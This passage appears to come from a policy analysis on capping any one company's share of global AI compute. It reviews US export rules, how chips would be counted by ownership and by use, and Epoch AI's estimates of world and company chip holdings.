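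The rule didn't require a world total. The numerator and denominator both came from the company's own records, so the rule was far easier to apply than a share cap would be. A company could also raise its own limit, since adding 300,000 H100e at home allowed it to place another 100,000 in restricted countries.

Because the limits counted only owned chips, a company could rent compute in a restricted country without affecting its percentages. The chips it rented out stayed in its total, whoever used them. BIS separately required an approved company to get permission before training the most advanced closed models outside the listed countries, or renting out compute for such training to a company based outside them.

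The rules required thorough reporting. Every February 1 and August 1, an approved company had to give BIS a chip count for each facility, covering itself and all its parents and subsidiaries. It had to state how many chips of each type it had bought, transferred and installed in countries not on the list, apart from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also had to break down its total compute, including chips transferred but not yet installed, and account for chips that were lost, damaged, moved or resold. It had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits, and BIS could revoke its approval if it failed to comply.

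Some of this would carry over well to a share cap. BIS made the owner of the chips responsible for the application, but the owner had to name the other parties involved in running the data center if it could not vouch for everything itself. Companies also had to report Chinese investors' stakes and loans. Small holdings in publicly traded companies were exempt, but investors acting together had to add up their holdings before using the exemption. A similar rule could stop friendly companies from splitting a fleet to stay under a cap.

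The wording also left gaps. The paragraph on limits does not specify how large a stake makes one company the parent of another, and it does not mention sister companies, which share a parent but do not own each other. BIS measured American companies' compliance with the 50% limit on the two reporting dates, so a company could exceed it in between.

### Country allocations

The rule set a fixed allocation for each country off the list. The default was 790 million TPP (Mayer Brown, 2025), which is about 50,000 H100e. A country that made satisfactory security commitments to the United States could have its allocation increased by up to 100%, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

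These allocations did not cover all the compute in a country. Once a company was approved, its chip imports counted against its own allowance instead of the host country's. Small orders that qualified for the low-processing-performance exception did not count against the country's allocation either, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* from the think tank CSIS. A country could therefore have had several times its allocation on its soil without any violation.

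CSIS also doubted that BIS could keep track of quotas. For small orders, BIS seemed to rely on buyers to report how much of their quota they had left. A buyer that had used up its quota could ask another company to order chips for it, and the exporter would generally not see that company pass the chips on. Any cap that assigns chips to the company named on the invoice has this weakness.

### The rule's legal status

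Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion rule until May 15, 2025, 120 days after its publication. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the company limits were probably never tested. The rule remained law until BIS formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026.

The announcement did not repeal anything. The Government Accountability Office found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the company limits were still in the published regulations that August.

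The law firm Morrison Foerster says the repeal covers "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). An investment newsletter lists the country allocations and the data center approval system, including its caps, among the parts removed (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The rule's percentages therefore no longer bind anyone, though they remain a drafting precedent.

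The same document introduced a test based on use. BIS had treated cloud computing as outside export law since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a license. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100e, to companies that are based or have their ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS (2026) presented the change as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

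The new test assigns compute to the user's corporate group, but it does not add up the group's compute across unconnected data centers. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the threshold applies to each data center, or to a set of data centers linked closely enough to share work. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100e from each of ten unconnected data centers would have 7,000 in all, but none of the ten would cross the threshold if it had no other such customers. A share cap would have to count all ten contracts together.

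### Counting chips twice, or not at all

If every company follows the same rule, every chip has exactly one holder and the shares add up to 100%. Errors appear when companies follow different rules. Imagine a world with 100 identical chips. Company A owns 60 and rents 30 of them to company B, which owns none. Company C owns and uses the other 40.

The shares are 60%, 0% and 40% by ownership, and 30%, 30% and 40% by use. If a regulator counts everything A owns and everything B uses, the shares add up to 130%, because the 30 rented chips are counted twice. If each company may choose its own definition, A will report the 30 chips it uses and B will report zero because it owns none. The shares then add up to 70%, because neither company reports the rented chips.

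If Google rented GPUs from SpaceX and then rented them to a third company, both Google and the third company would have a contract to use them. A use test should count only the last contract in such a chain. It should also count chips that nobody has rented as their owner's, since the owner can use them whenever it likes. Otherwise, a cloud company's spare capacity would be counted for no one.

If an American company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. The proposals to hold China to a fraction of American compute would have to specify one of these measures. A count by location would miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a count by use would have to subtract those chips from the American total.

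### One test or two

The two tests cover different companies. The percentages below are shares of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. They are based on Epoch AI's median estimates and count each corporate group as a whole.

| Company | Share by ownership | Share by use |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 21% | 14% |
| Meta | 11% | 11% |
| OpenAI | about 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic | about 0% | 7% |
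| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 3% | 4% |

Google would exceed a 20% cap on the compute an actor owns, but nobody on this list would exceed a 20% cap on the compute an actor uses. A 10% cap on use would limit OpenAI, which a cap on ownership could never do.

A test based only on ownership would rest on better evidence than one based on use. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's purchases is 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100e, or about 16% either side of the midpoint. The interval for DeepMind's use is proportionally much wider. The interval for OpenAI's use corresponds to 8% to 14% of running compute, so nobody could say with confidence whether OpenAI had exceeded a 10% cap. Ownership is also harder to change quickly than a lease.

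A single test based on who uses the chips comes closer to what most people would mean by a developer's compute, but it depends on details of private contracts that are found only in cloud companies' records. It would also let a hyperscaler own most of the world's chips as long as it rented them out. The hyperscaler could then decide who got compute and at what price, and could take the chips back as the leases expired.

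Parallel tests would give each group an ownership share and a use share, and exceeding the limit on either would count as a breach. Colossus 1 could count toward SpaceX's ownership share and Anthropic's use share without double counting, provided that nobody adds the two shares together. The two limits could differ. For example, a government might accept a higher ownership share for companies that rent out most of their chips.

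A second test requires a second set of records and leaves more room for dispute, especially over short leases. A company near its use limit could rent chips to a partner for the week of the reporting date and then take them back. Averaging use over a quarter would make this much less effective. The regulator could also keep counting chips as the owner's until a lease has run for some minimum period, perhaps six months, though this would ignore some genuine short-term customers.

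## Define the world total

No official count of the world's AI chips appears to exist, so the denominator has to be an estimate. The figure of roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI, which built a model to infer the total from chip sellers' financial accounts.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but rarely gives the number of chips. Epoch AI uses remarks from the company's earnings calls to divide the revenue among chip types, then divides each part by an average price:

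chips of one type = revenue from AI hardware × that type's share of revenue ÷ average price

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's revenue from its new Blackwell generation was about $11 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200 in a GB200 cabinet at $33,000 to $42,000. At those prices, the revenue corresponds to between 262,000 and 333,000 GPUs, or about 660,000 to 840,000 H100e. The price range is wide because some reports give prices for bare GPUs and others for whole servers, and Nvidia records part of a server's price on a different line of its accounts.

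Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors partly cancel out in H100e. The model's total is about 10.7 million, which is about 7% below the roughly 11.6 million that Huang's figures imply.

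Google's chips require more guesswork. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for 90% of those, so it spent about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the estimated manufacturing cost, which gives about $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

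Epoch AI first used the size of Amazon's data centers to estimate that the company had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then announced in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that number. AMD usually combines its AI GPUs with its server processors in its accounts, so the AMD estimate depends on a few remarks by executives. The estimate for Huawei combines analysts' shipment figures. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes the number of chips it sells.

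| Chip designer | Main evidence | H100e sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue and prices | over 13 million |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and estimated prices | 3.7 million |
| AMD | Revenue and prices | over 1 million |
| Amazon | Company announcement | 0.9 million |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | 0.7 million |
| Cambricon | Annual report | under 0.1 million |

The rows add up to a little under 20 million. Some of the gap is rounding. The AMD figure also stops in September 2025, and the Amazon figure covers only Trainium2.

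Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for most of its quarterly estimates for individual chip types, and the upper bound is typically twice the lower. It does not appear to have published an interval for the world total, but we can estimate a rough one from the ranges for each designer, which are about 16% either way for Nvidia and 20% for Google. If the designers' errors are independent, the total was probably between 18 million and 22 million H100e. That range covers errors in counting the chips in the table, but not chips that the model omits.

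### The total in 2026

The latest world total in Epoch AI's written reports still appears to be for the end of 2025, though Epoch AI updated the underlying data in late November 2026. According to its more recent figures for growth, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023.

The world's stock tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so buyers added about 13 million that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they would add another 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million by the end of December. Multiplying the 20 million by 2.6, the annual growth rate for the whole stock, gives almost the same total.

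In January 2026, Epoch AI was still estimating that quarterly sales grew 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If sales grew at that rate, the total would reach about 64 million H100e. This older trend began in 2022, so it included the surge after ChatGPT's release. The two projections differ by 11 million H100e, more than half of all the compute sold by the end of 2025.

Growth may have slowed further since, though the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July, so the slowdown could be a lull before the new chips arrive. Google's supply of TPUs shows no sign of slowing. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than half as much as Google had received in total by the end of 2025.

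### What the total leaves out

Several companies make AI chips that the model does not cover. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If Meta had deployed 500,000 chips, each a fifth as fast as an H100, they would add 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the total. Microsoft has released little information about its Maia chips. Intel aimed to sell up to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, and probably fell well short. Startups such as Cerebras and Groq also sell some AI chips.

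Epoch AI estimates that all these omissions together probably come to less than 10% of the world's AI compute. If they came to the full 10%, the true total for 2025 would be about 22 million, and Google's share of the chips sold would be 22% or 23% instead of 25%. For Meta and Microsoft, however, a complete count would raise their own holdings as well as the total.

Uncertainty about the figures for Chinese chips hardly affects the world total but greatly affects China's share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 530,000 H100e in 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Using the US government's much lower estimate of 200,000 chips would reduce that figure by at least 370,000 H100e. The difference is only about 2% of the world total but more than a third of the compute that all Chinese companies owned. Epoch AI suspects that the government counted only chips made entirely within China.

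Epoch AI has used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Its estimate for Chinese owners, which uses a different method, is just over 5%. Some of the gap may come from counting chips by location rather than by owner, but anyone ruling on China's share would have to explain all of it.

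Smuggled chips distort the world total less than they distort the shares. Nvidia recorded a sale when it delivered them, so they are already among the 20 million, probably under the wrong owner. The same is true of chips in secret government data centers, if those chips are commercial. Only a manufacturer that hid its production could add compute that the model leaves out entirely. There appears to be no public estimate of secret government fleets, and because they are missing from the list of owners, a state's share could look too small even if the world total were perfect.

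The total deliberately excludes consumer GPUs. Nvidia's gaming, professional and automotive chips bring in only about a tenth of its revenue and are useful at most for small-scale AI work. Nobody seems to have converted their compute to H100e. Leaving them out is reasonable for a cap on frontier compute, since gamers' computers are scattered among millions of homes.

Retired chips stay in the total because the model never subtracts them. The effect is small while sales grow this fast. In Epoch AI's data, the chips sold in 2022 amounted to about 280,000 H100e, so scrapping them all would have reduced the total for 2025 by 1.4%. Scrapping all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 would have reduced it by about 8%. If growth stopped, counting retired chips would soon become one of the largest errors.

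The total also excludes manufacturers' unsold stock. Cambricon is a rare case where the amount is public. It produced 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, leaving about 8% of its output unsold. Most other designers' unsold chips would be hard to count from outside. A chip designer that also trains frontier models could use this exclusion to build up a reserve, so a cap should count a company's finished chips as its own until it sells them.

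### Sold or running

A large part of the 20 million was not yet in use at the end of 2025. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it had cut that to weeks. Many GB200 cabinets sat unused for months in early 2025 because they overheated. Epoch AI allows for a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters and says that detailed evidence is lacking.

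The operational total is 16 million H100e with a one-quarter lag and 12 million with a two-quarter lag, so the midpoint is 14 million. That is a derived figure, but it fits Epoch AI's more detailed work on two large owners. Epoch's median estimates are that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running. Applied to 20 million, those percentages give 13.8 million and 14.8 million.

The calculation needs to assume the same lag between sale and use in the numerator and the denominator. Google's 21% share of running compute assumes that 69% of its own chips were in use but 80% of the world's. If 69% is right for both, its share was 25%, the same as its share of sales. That difference would determine whether Google exceeded a 23% cap.

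A single average lag can also give the wrong total when some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives an extreme hypothetical in which two-thirds of chips spend a year in storage and the rest start running immediately. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would put the operational total for 2025 at about 6.7 million H100e, the stock from a year earlier. The correct total would be about 11 million, because a third of the 13 million H100e sold during the year would already be running.

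### Which compute is "frontier"

The total so far includes every AI chip from the designers in the table, however old or slow. A regulator who wanted to count only frontier compute could exclude slower chips, exclude small clusters, or count only what frontier developers use.

Counting only chips that meet a minimum speed can greatly change actors' shares of the world total. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, Google had received about 3.1 million H100e of TPUs by early November 2025. Requiring at least an H100's rated speed would exclude 94% of that compute, including all TPUv6e chips, which have 93% of an H100's speed. Lowering the minimum to 90% of an H100's speed would exclude only 26%.

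The stricter cutoff would also exclude every Trainium2 and Huawei chip. The total compute sold worldwide would fall from 20 million H100e to roughly 14 million, and Google's share would fall from 25% to between 10% and 15%. But frontier developers use the excluded chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2s made up about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025.

Designers can also build chips to fall just below a cutoff, as Nvidia did with the H20. They might even get below it without designing a slower chip, by selling the same silicon in smaller units. A Blackwell GPU consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and Huang's presentation counted each piece as a GPU, which turned 3 million GPUs into 6 million. The whole package in a GB200 cabinet rates about 2.5 H100e, so each half rates about 1.3. A rule that counted only chips above 2 H100e would include the package but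 might miss the halves if Nvidia sold them separately. Adding up all chips by rated speed removes this incentive, because a chip with half the speed counts half as much.

A minimum cluster size has a better rationale, because training a large model requires many chips that work together, but it would quickly become outdated. The largest single site had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since August of that year, according to Epoch AI. By mid-2026, Colossus 2 had around 1.1 million H100e. A minimum set at the 2024 record would have covered one site at first and dozens of ordinary ones by then.

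The largest clusters are also a poor guide to what frontier training needs. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the biggest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. Final training runs are also only part of the work. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and that about half of all its compute in 2025 served users. Smaller clusters can do much of this work. An owner could also report one campus as several clusters, so the rule would need a test for when two buildings are linked closely enough to count as one.

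The narrowest total includes only the compute that frontier developers use. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the errors in these five estimates are independent, the 90% interval is roughly 5.2 million to 7.5 million, which is proportionally wider than the interval for all chips sold. The total also depends on which developers are included. Epoch AI says it knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier work, and adding a sixth developer with 1 million H100e would reduce OpenAI's share of this total from 28% to 24%.

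### OpenAI by four totals

Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, based mainly on the company's disclosed power capacity. The totals marked "derived" combine several of Epoch AI's estimates.

| World total | H100e | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI chip sold | about 20 million | 9% |
| Operational chips | about 14 million (derived) | 12% |
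| Chips sold with at least an H100's speed | about 14 million (derived) | 12% |
| Compute used by five frontier developers | 6.1 million | 28% |

Because the operational total could be anywhere from 12 million to 16 million, OpenAI's 12% share could be anywhere from 11% to 15%. OpenAI would therefore exceed a 10% cap under every total except the first, and a 25% cap only under the last.

The 9% figure is the least defensible of the four because it divides running chips by a total that includes chips still in boxes. That total works well for a test of ownership, where the numerator also counts chips bought. A test of use should divide the actor's running chips by the world's running chips, even though the world's operational total is less certain.

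The 28% is consistent in that respect, but it measures something narrower. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's compute. Its later median estimates for their share were 31% of all chips sold and 38% of the 16 million chips running, assuming a one-quarter lag. With a two-quarter lag the share is 51%, so the finding also depends on the lag. The rest of the compute probably went to smaller developers, openly downloadable models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

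Much of that compute could move to frontier work under a new contract. A total without it would exclude supply that a frontier developer's rivals might use to expand. Counting all AI chips by rated speed is therefore the better basis for a cap, and the five developers' combined use could be a separate statistic.

The choice between the total for frontier developers and the total for everyone may become less important. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of running compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's only tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. The two totals would then be close.

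### When the total moves

Correcting an error in one company's chip count can raise another company's share. When Epoch AI reduced its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by 1.1 million, the world total fell by about 0.7 million H100e. With those chips included, Google's 5 million H100e would have been 24.1% of the total instead of 25%. Under a 24.5% cap, the correction alone would have put Google in breach.

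A company's share of running compute would also rise if its rivals scrapped old chips or had technical problems at their data centers. If the total includes only frontier developers, the share could rise just because one rival stopped being a frontier developer. For example, if Meta had closed its lab at the end of 2025 and used the chips for advertising, OpenAI's share would have risen from 28% to 34%.

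Forcing a company to sell chips because of events like these would be hard to justify. A cap could instead bar a company over the limit from acquiring more compute until its share falls, and require it to sell or release chips only if its own purchases or leases caused the breach. If the world total kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, a company at 25% that stopped acquiring compute would fall below 20% in about three months.

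The regulator would still need to watch for companies that time their purchases. If only running chips count, a company can keep new ones in a warehouse until after the reporting date. If chips sold to a server maker count as the server maker's compute, the eventual owner can delay delivery. Both tricks would be less useful if the regulator used two tests, an ownership test that counts delivered and ordered chips and a use test that counts running ones.

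### The same date for both halves

When the world total is older than the company's figure, the share comes out too high:

measured share = true share × *g*^*d*

Here *g* is the yearly growth factor of the world total and *d* is the gap between the two dates in years. If the world total grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, a one-month gap inflates the share by about 8%. A three-month gap inflates it by 27%, so a true share of 20% would appear to be 25%. If the company's figure is the older one, its share comes out too low by the same factor.

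The data already contain gaps like this. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, and Broadcom's ends around the start of November. Epoch AI converts their results to calendar quarters by assuming that sales arrive at a constant rate within each period. When sales are growing, this assumption places slightly too many of them early in the period. Amazon announced its 1.4 million chips on February 5, 2026, and Epoch AI uses that number for December 31. Epoch AI suggests that the difference in dates and uncertainty about whether the chips were running or merely delivered could together add an error of about 10%.

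The world total is also known only after a delay. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its analysis of hyperscalers' holdings because the data were not final. A regulator could project the total forward instead of waiting, but the ruling might then depend on the projection. A company with 11 million H100e at the end of 2026 would have 21% of a projected 53 million and 17% of a projected 64 million, so it would exceed a 20% cap under the first projection but not the second. Ruling on a past date for which the company's holdings and the world total are both complete is safer, even though the regulator would then learn of a breach months after it happened.

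## Estimate holdings from public evidence

Few large AI companies publish a list of their chips, so outsiders must estimate holdings from indirect evidence. The most useful evidence is chipmakers' disclosures about their customers, the power capacity of a developer's data centers, and the developer's spending on cloud computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers find plausible, calculates the developer's compute, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval is reliable only if the input ranges are, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of them involve guesswork.

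### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its buyers

Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. These are mostly direct customers, which include server makers that pass the chips on to others. Executives' remarks on earnings calls are more useful because they appear to cover the final buyers. For the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

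A year later, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers". Unlike the earlier group, this one includes Meta, which buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's data-center products. The five companies' combined share had therefore dropped from roughly 60% to a little over 50%, which is easy to miss because the two reported figures look the same apart from the new label.

Remarks like these establish the total for the group, and analysts' estimates help divide it among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024.

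| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: scaled to total revenue | Epoch AI: share of data-center revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 4.7% | about 5% |

Epoch AI scaled Omdia's chip counts so that the five companies made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a share it chose partly to match Bloomberg's figure. The agreement between the two sources is therefore evidence only for the companies' relative sizes, since the scaling made the group totals match. The last column is higher because data-center products brought in only about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and hyperscalers presumably bought no gaming chips.

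Omdia's unscaled count for Meta is harder to accept. Omdia estimates that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta announced that January that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed buying that many, and Omdia may have counted only part of the year.

The 2024 shares are also a weak guide to 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power. To update Meta's share, Epoch AI looked at Meta's capital spending, which reached $72 billion in 2025. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of that spending than in 2024, even though AI was presumably driving it up. A share of about 13% avoids this decline, but the increase is a judgment call. When Epoch AI tried to estimate Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got 11% again for Meta, and 18% instead of 21% for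 Microsoft.

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers get a discount of around 5% to 10%. The correction is:

chips per dollar, compared with the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Here *d* is the discount and *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market. The numerator is the average price across all buyers, and the denominator is the hyperscalers' price, both as fractions of the full price. With *h* at 50%, the result is between 1.03 and 1.06.

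Meta's 13% of revenue therefore bought about 13.6% of the chips. That share of the 13 million H100e Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 is just under 1.8 million. The full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives 1.84 million. Meta also buys AMD's chips. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes a share between 30% and 60% for 2025. These purchases add about 460,000 H100e. The total for Meta is 2.31 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.87 million to 2.84 million.

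Analysts pay less attention to Oracle, so estimates of its share depend more on its capital spending. It spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half as much as Meta, but it leases its buildings and puts the "vast majority" into equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7% to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, or just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters. By September, Oracle's largest site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e, or about half that total, which is believable for a company's biggest project. A *Financial Times* report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GPUs for Abilene fits less well, since that many GPUs with their networking would cost about $20 billion.

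### What the allocation leaves over

About a quarter of Nvidia's compute goes to owners that this method cannot identify in any detail. Most are probably smaller cloud companies, some of them building for national governments' AI programs. This quarter also includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that buyers in mainland China obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia compute in breach of US export controls in 2024 and 2025, compared with a median estimate of 400,000 through official sales since 2022. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share of the world's owned compute from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%.

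Chips that a company designs for itself are usually easy to assign to an owner. As far as outsiders know, Google owned all of its TPUs through 2025. That changes in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, they would come to about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic is thought to have used in total at the end of 2025. A regulator who still assigned every TPU to Google would leave all of these chips out of Anthropic's total.

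### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity it used at the end of each year: 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI turns the last of these into H100e as follows:

1. **Interpret the figure.** OpenAI did not say whether it meant IT power or the power of whole buildings. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance to IT power, the more common usage in the industry. On the other reading, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, which seems too low.
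2. **Allow for errors.** The disclosed figure may be off by up to 0.05 GW from rounding, and OpenAI's own total may be somewhat wrong. After these adjustments, the median is 1.95 GW and the 90% interval runs from 1.44 to 2.29 GW.
3. **Work out which chips drew the power.** OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so old chips stay in the fleet. The model therefore gives each year's new megawatts the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, shifted by a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters. A longer lag means fewer of the newest chips.
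4. **Convert the chips to H100e.** This step uses the watts and rated speed of each type of chip.

In the model, OpenAI's fleet has about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell by the end of 2025. At that ratio, 1.95 GW would run about 680,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.84 million H100e. The full simulation gives a median of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The median is lower, probably because the simulation also includes some older A100s, which produce less computing power per watt.

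A rounding error of up to 0.05 GW hardly matters for 2025, when it is under 3% of the total, but it is 25% of the 2023 figure. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's published chart to try to recover another decimal place, but the bars matched the rounded labels.

### The same fleet from its cloud bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, while a share needs a figure for one date, so the first step is to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending when 2025 ended. If spending grew smoothly by a factor *g* per year, then:

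year-end rate = annual spending × ln(*g*) ÷ (1 − 1/*g*)

H100e = year-end rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI's spending grew by a factor of 2.4, which, assuming smooth growth, gives a rate of about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e for that date, with a 90% interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. At that spending rate, the median implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. At the August 2025 survey prices of $1.30 to $1.60, the same money would have rented between 1.7 million and 2.1 million H100e.

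The two medians for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%. For the end of 2024, however, the median based on spending is 506,000 H100e, about a third higher than the 384,000 based on power. The close match in 2025 was therefore probably partly luck, although the intervals overlap in both years. Epoch AI uses the power figures for its headline estimate because they describe a single date and need no assumption about prices.

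Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 gives some support to this estimate. Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Companies often single out a customer when it reaches 10% of revenue, though Nvidia did not say that this one had. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold.

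### Anthropic's power and Anthropic's bill

The two methods give different results for Anthropic, which has about 75% of OpenAI's power capacity but 42% of its cloud spending. The power figure, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The spending figure comes from a reported bill of $6.8 billion for the year.

Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memo but uses a wide power range, 1.0 to 1.9 GW, because the memo came from a rival. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about 52% of the power and that Nvidia chips and TPUs drew the rest. This mix provides about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The exact mix matters little, since raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

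Anthropic's bill implies a much smaller fleet. If its spending grew smoothly, it was spending about $11 billion a year by the end of 2025. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour implied for OpenAI, that would have rented about 720,000 H100e, which is below the published interval.

One of Epoch AI's explanations is timing, since the bill covers the whole year. But even if Anthropic's spending rate quadrupled during 2025, about the steepest growth Epoch AI considers plausible, the bill would have supported only about 850,000 H100e at OpenAI's price.

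Anthropic's cheaper TPUs and Trainium chips could explain the rest of the gap. Assuming the steepest growth, a price of about $1.20 per H100e-hour would close it completely. That is roughly 30% less than OpenAI's implied price, which is plausible given how much less TPUs cost to own and run.

Differences in power efficiency explain less. Anthropic's fleet produces fewer H100e per megawatt than OpenAI's, but the 1.19 million already takes this into account.

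Finally, the memo and the bill may count different things. If OpenAI's 1.4 GW figure referred to whole buildings, Anthropic's IT power might have been nearer 1.0 GW, or about 870,000 H100e. Steep growth alone would then nearly reconcile the figures. Deliberate distortion is a less likely explanation, since a company courting investors has more reason to understate a rival's capacity than to exaggerate it.

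The known data centers support the larger estimate. Project Rainier, the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses, had about 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 more, and at least one analyst assigns that capacity to Anthropic. If Anthropic had 720,000 H100e in all, these two sites would leave only about 50,000 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs it was also renting from Amazon and Google.

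The conflict also distorts Anthropic's apparent growth. Nobody has published a power figure for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI uses spending to estimate 209,000 H100e for that date. Comparing this with the power-based estimate of 1.19 million suggests that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in a year, but using spending for both dates gives three- to fourfold growth.

### Labs that share a parent's chips

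Most of the compute used by Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs doesn't appear on any cloud bill that outsiders can see, and neither Google nor Meta has said what fraction of its chips its lab receives. The estimates start with the parent company's total chips, subtract those not yet running, and multiply by a guess at the lab's share.

For DeepMind, Epoch AI makes one guess about the half of Google's running compute that serves Google Cloud and another about the half that serves Google itself:

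DeepMind's portion = 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

Applying this to Google's 3.4 million running H100e gives 1.58 million. But the 35% could be anywhere from 20% to 61%, and the 57% anywhere from 40% to 81%.

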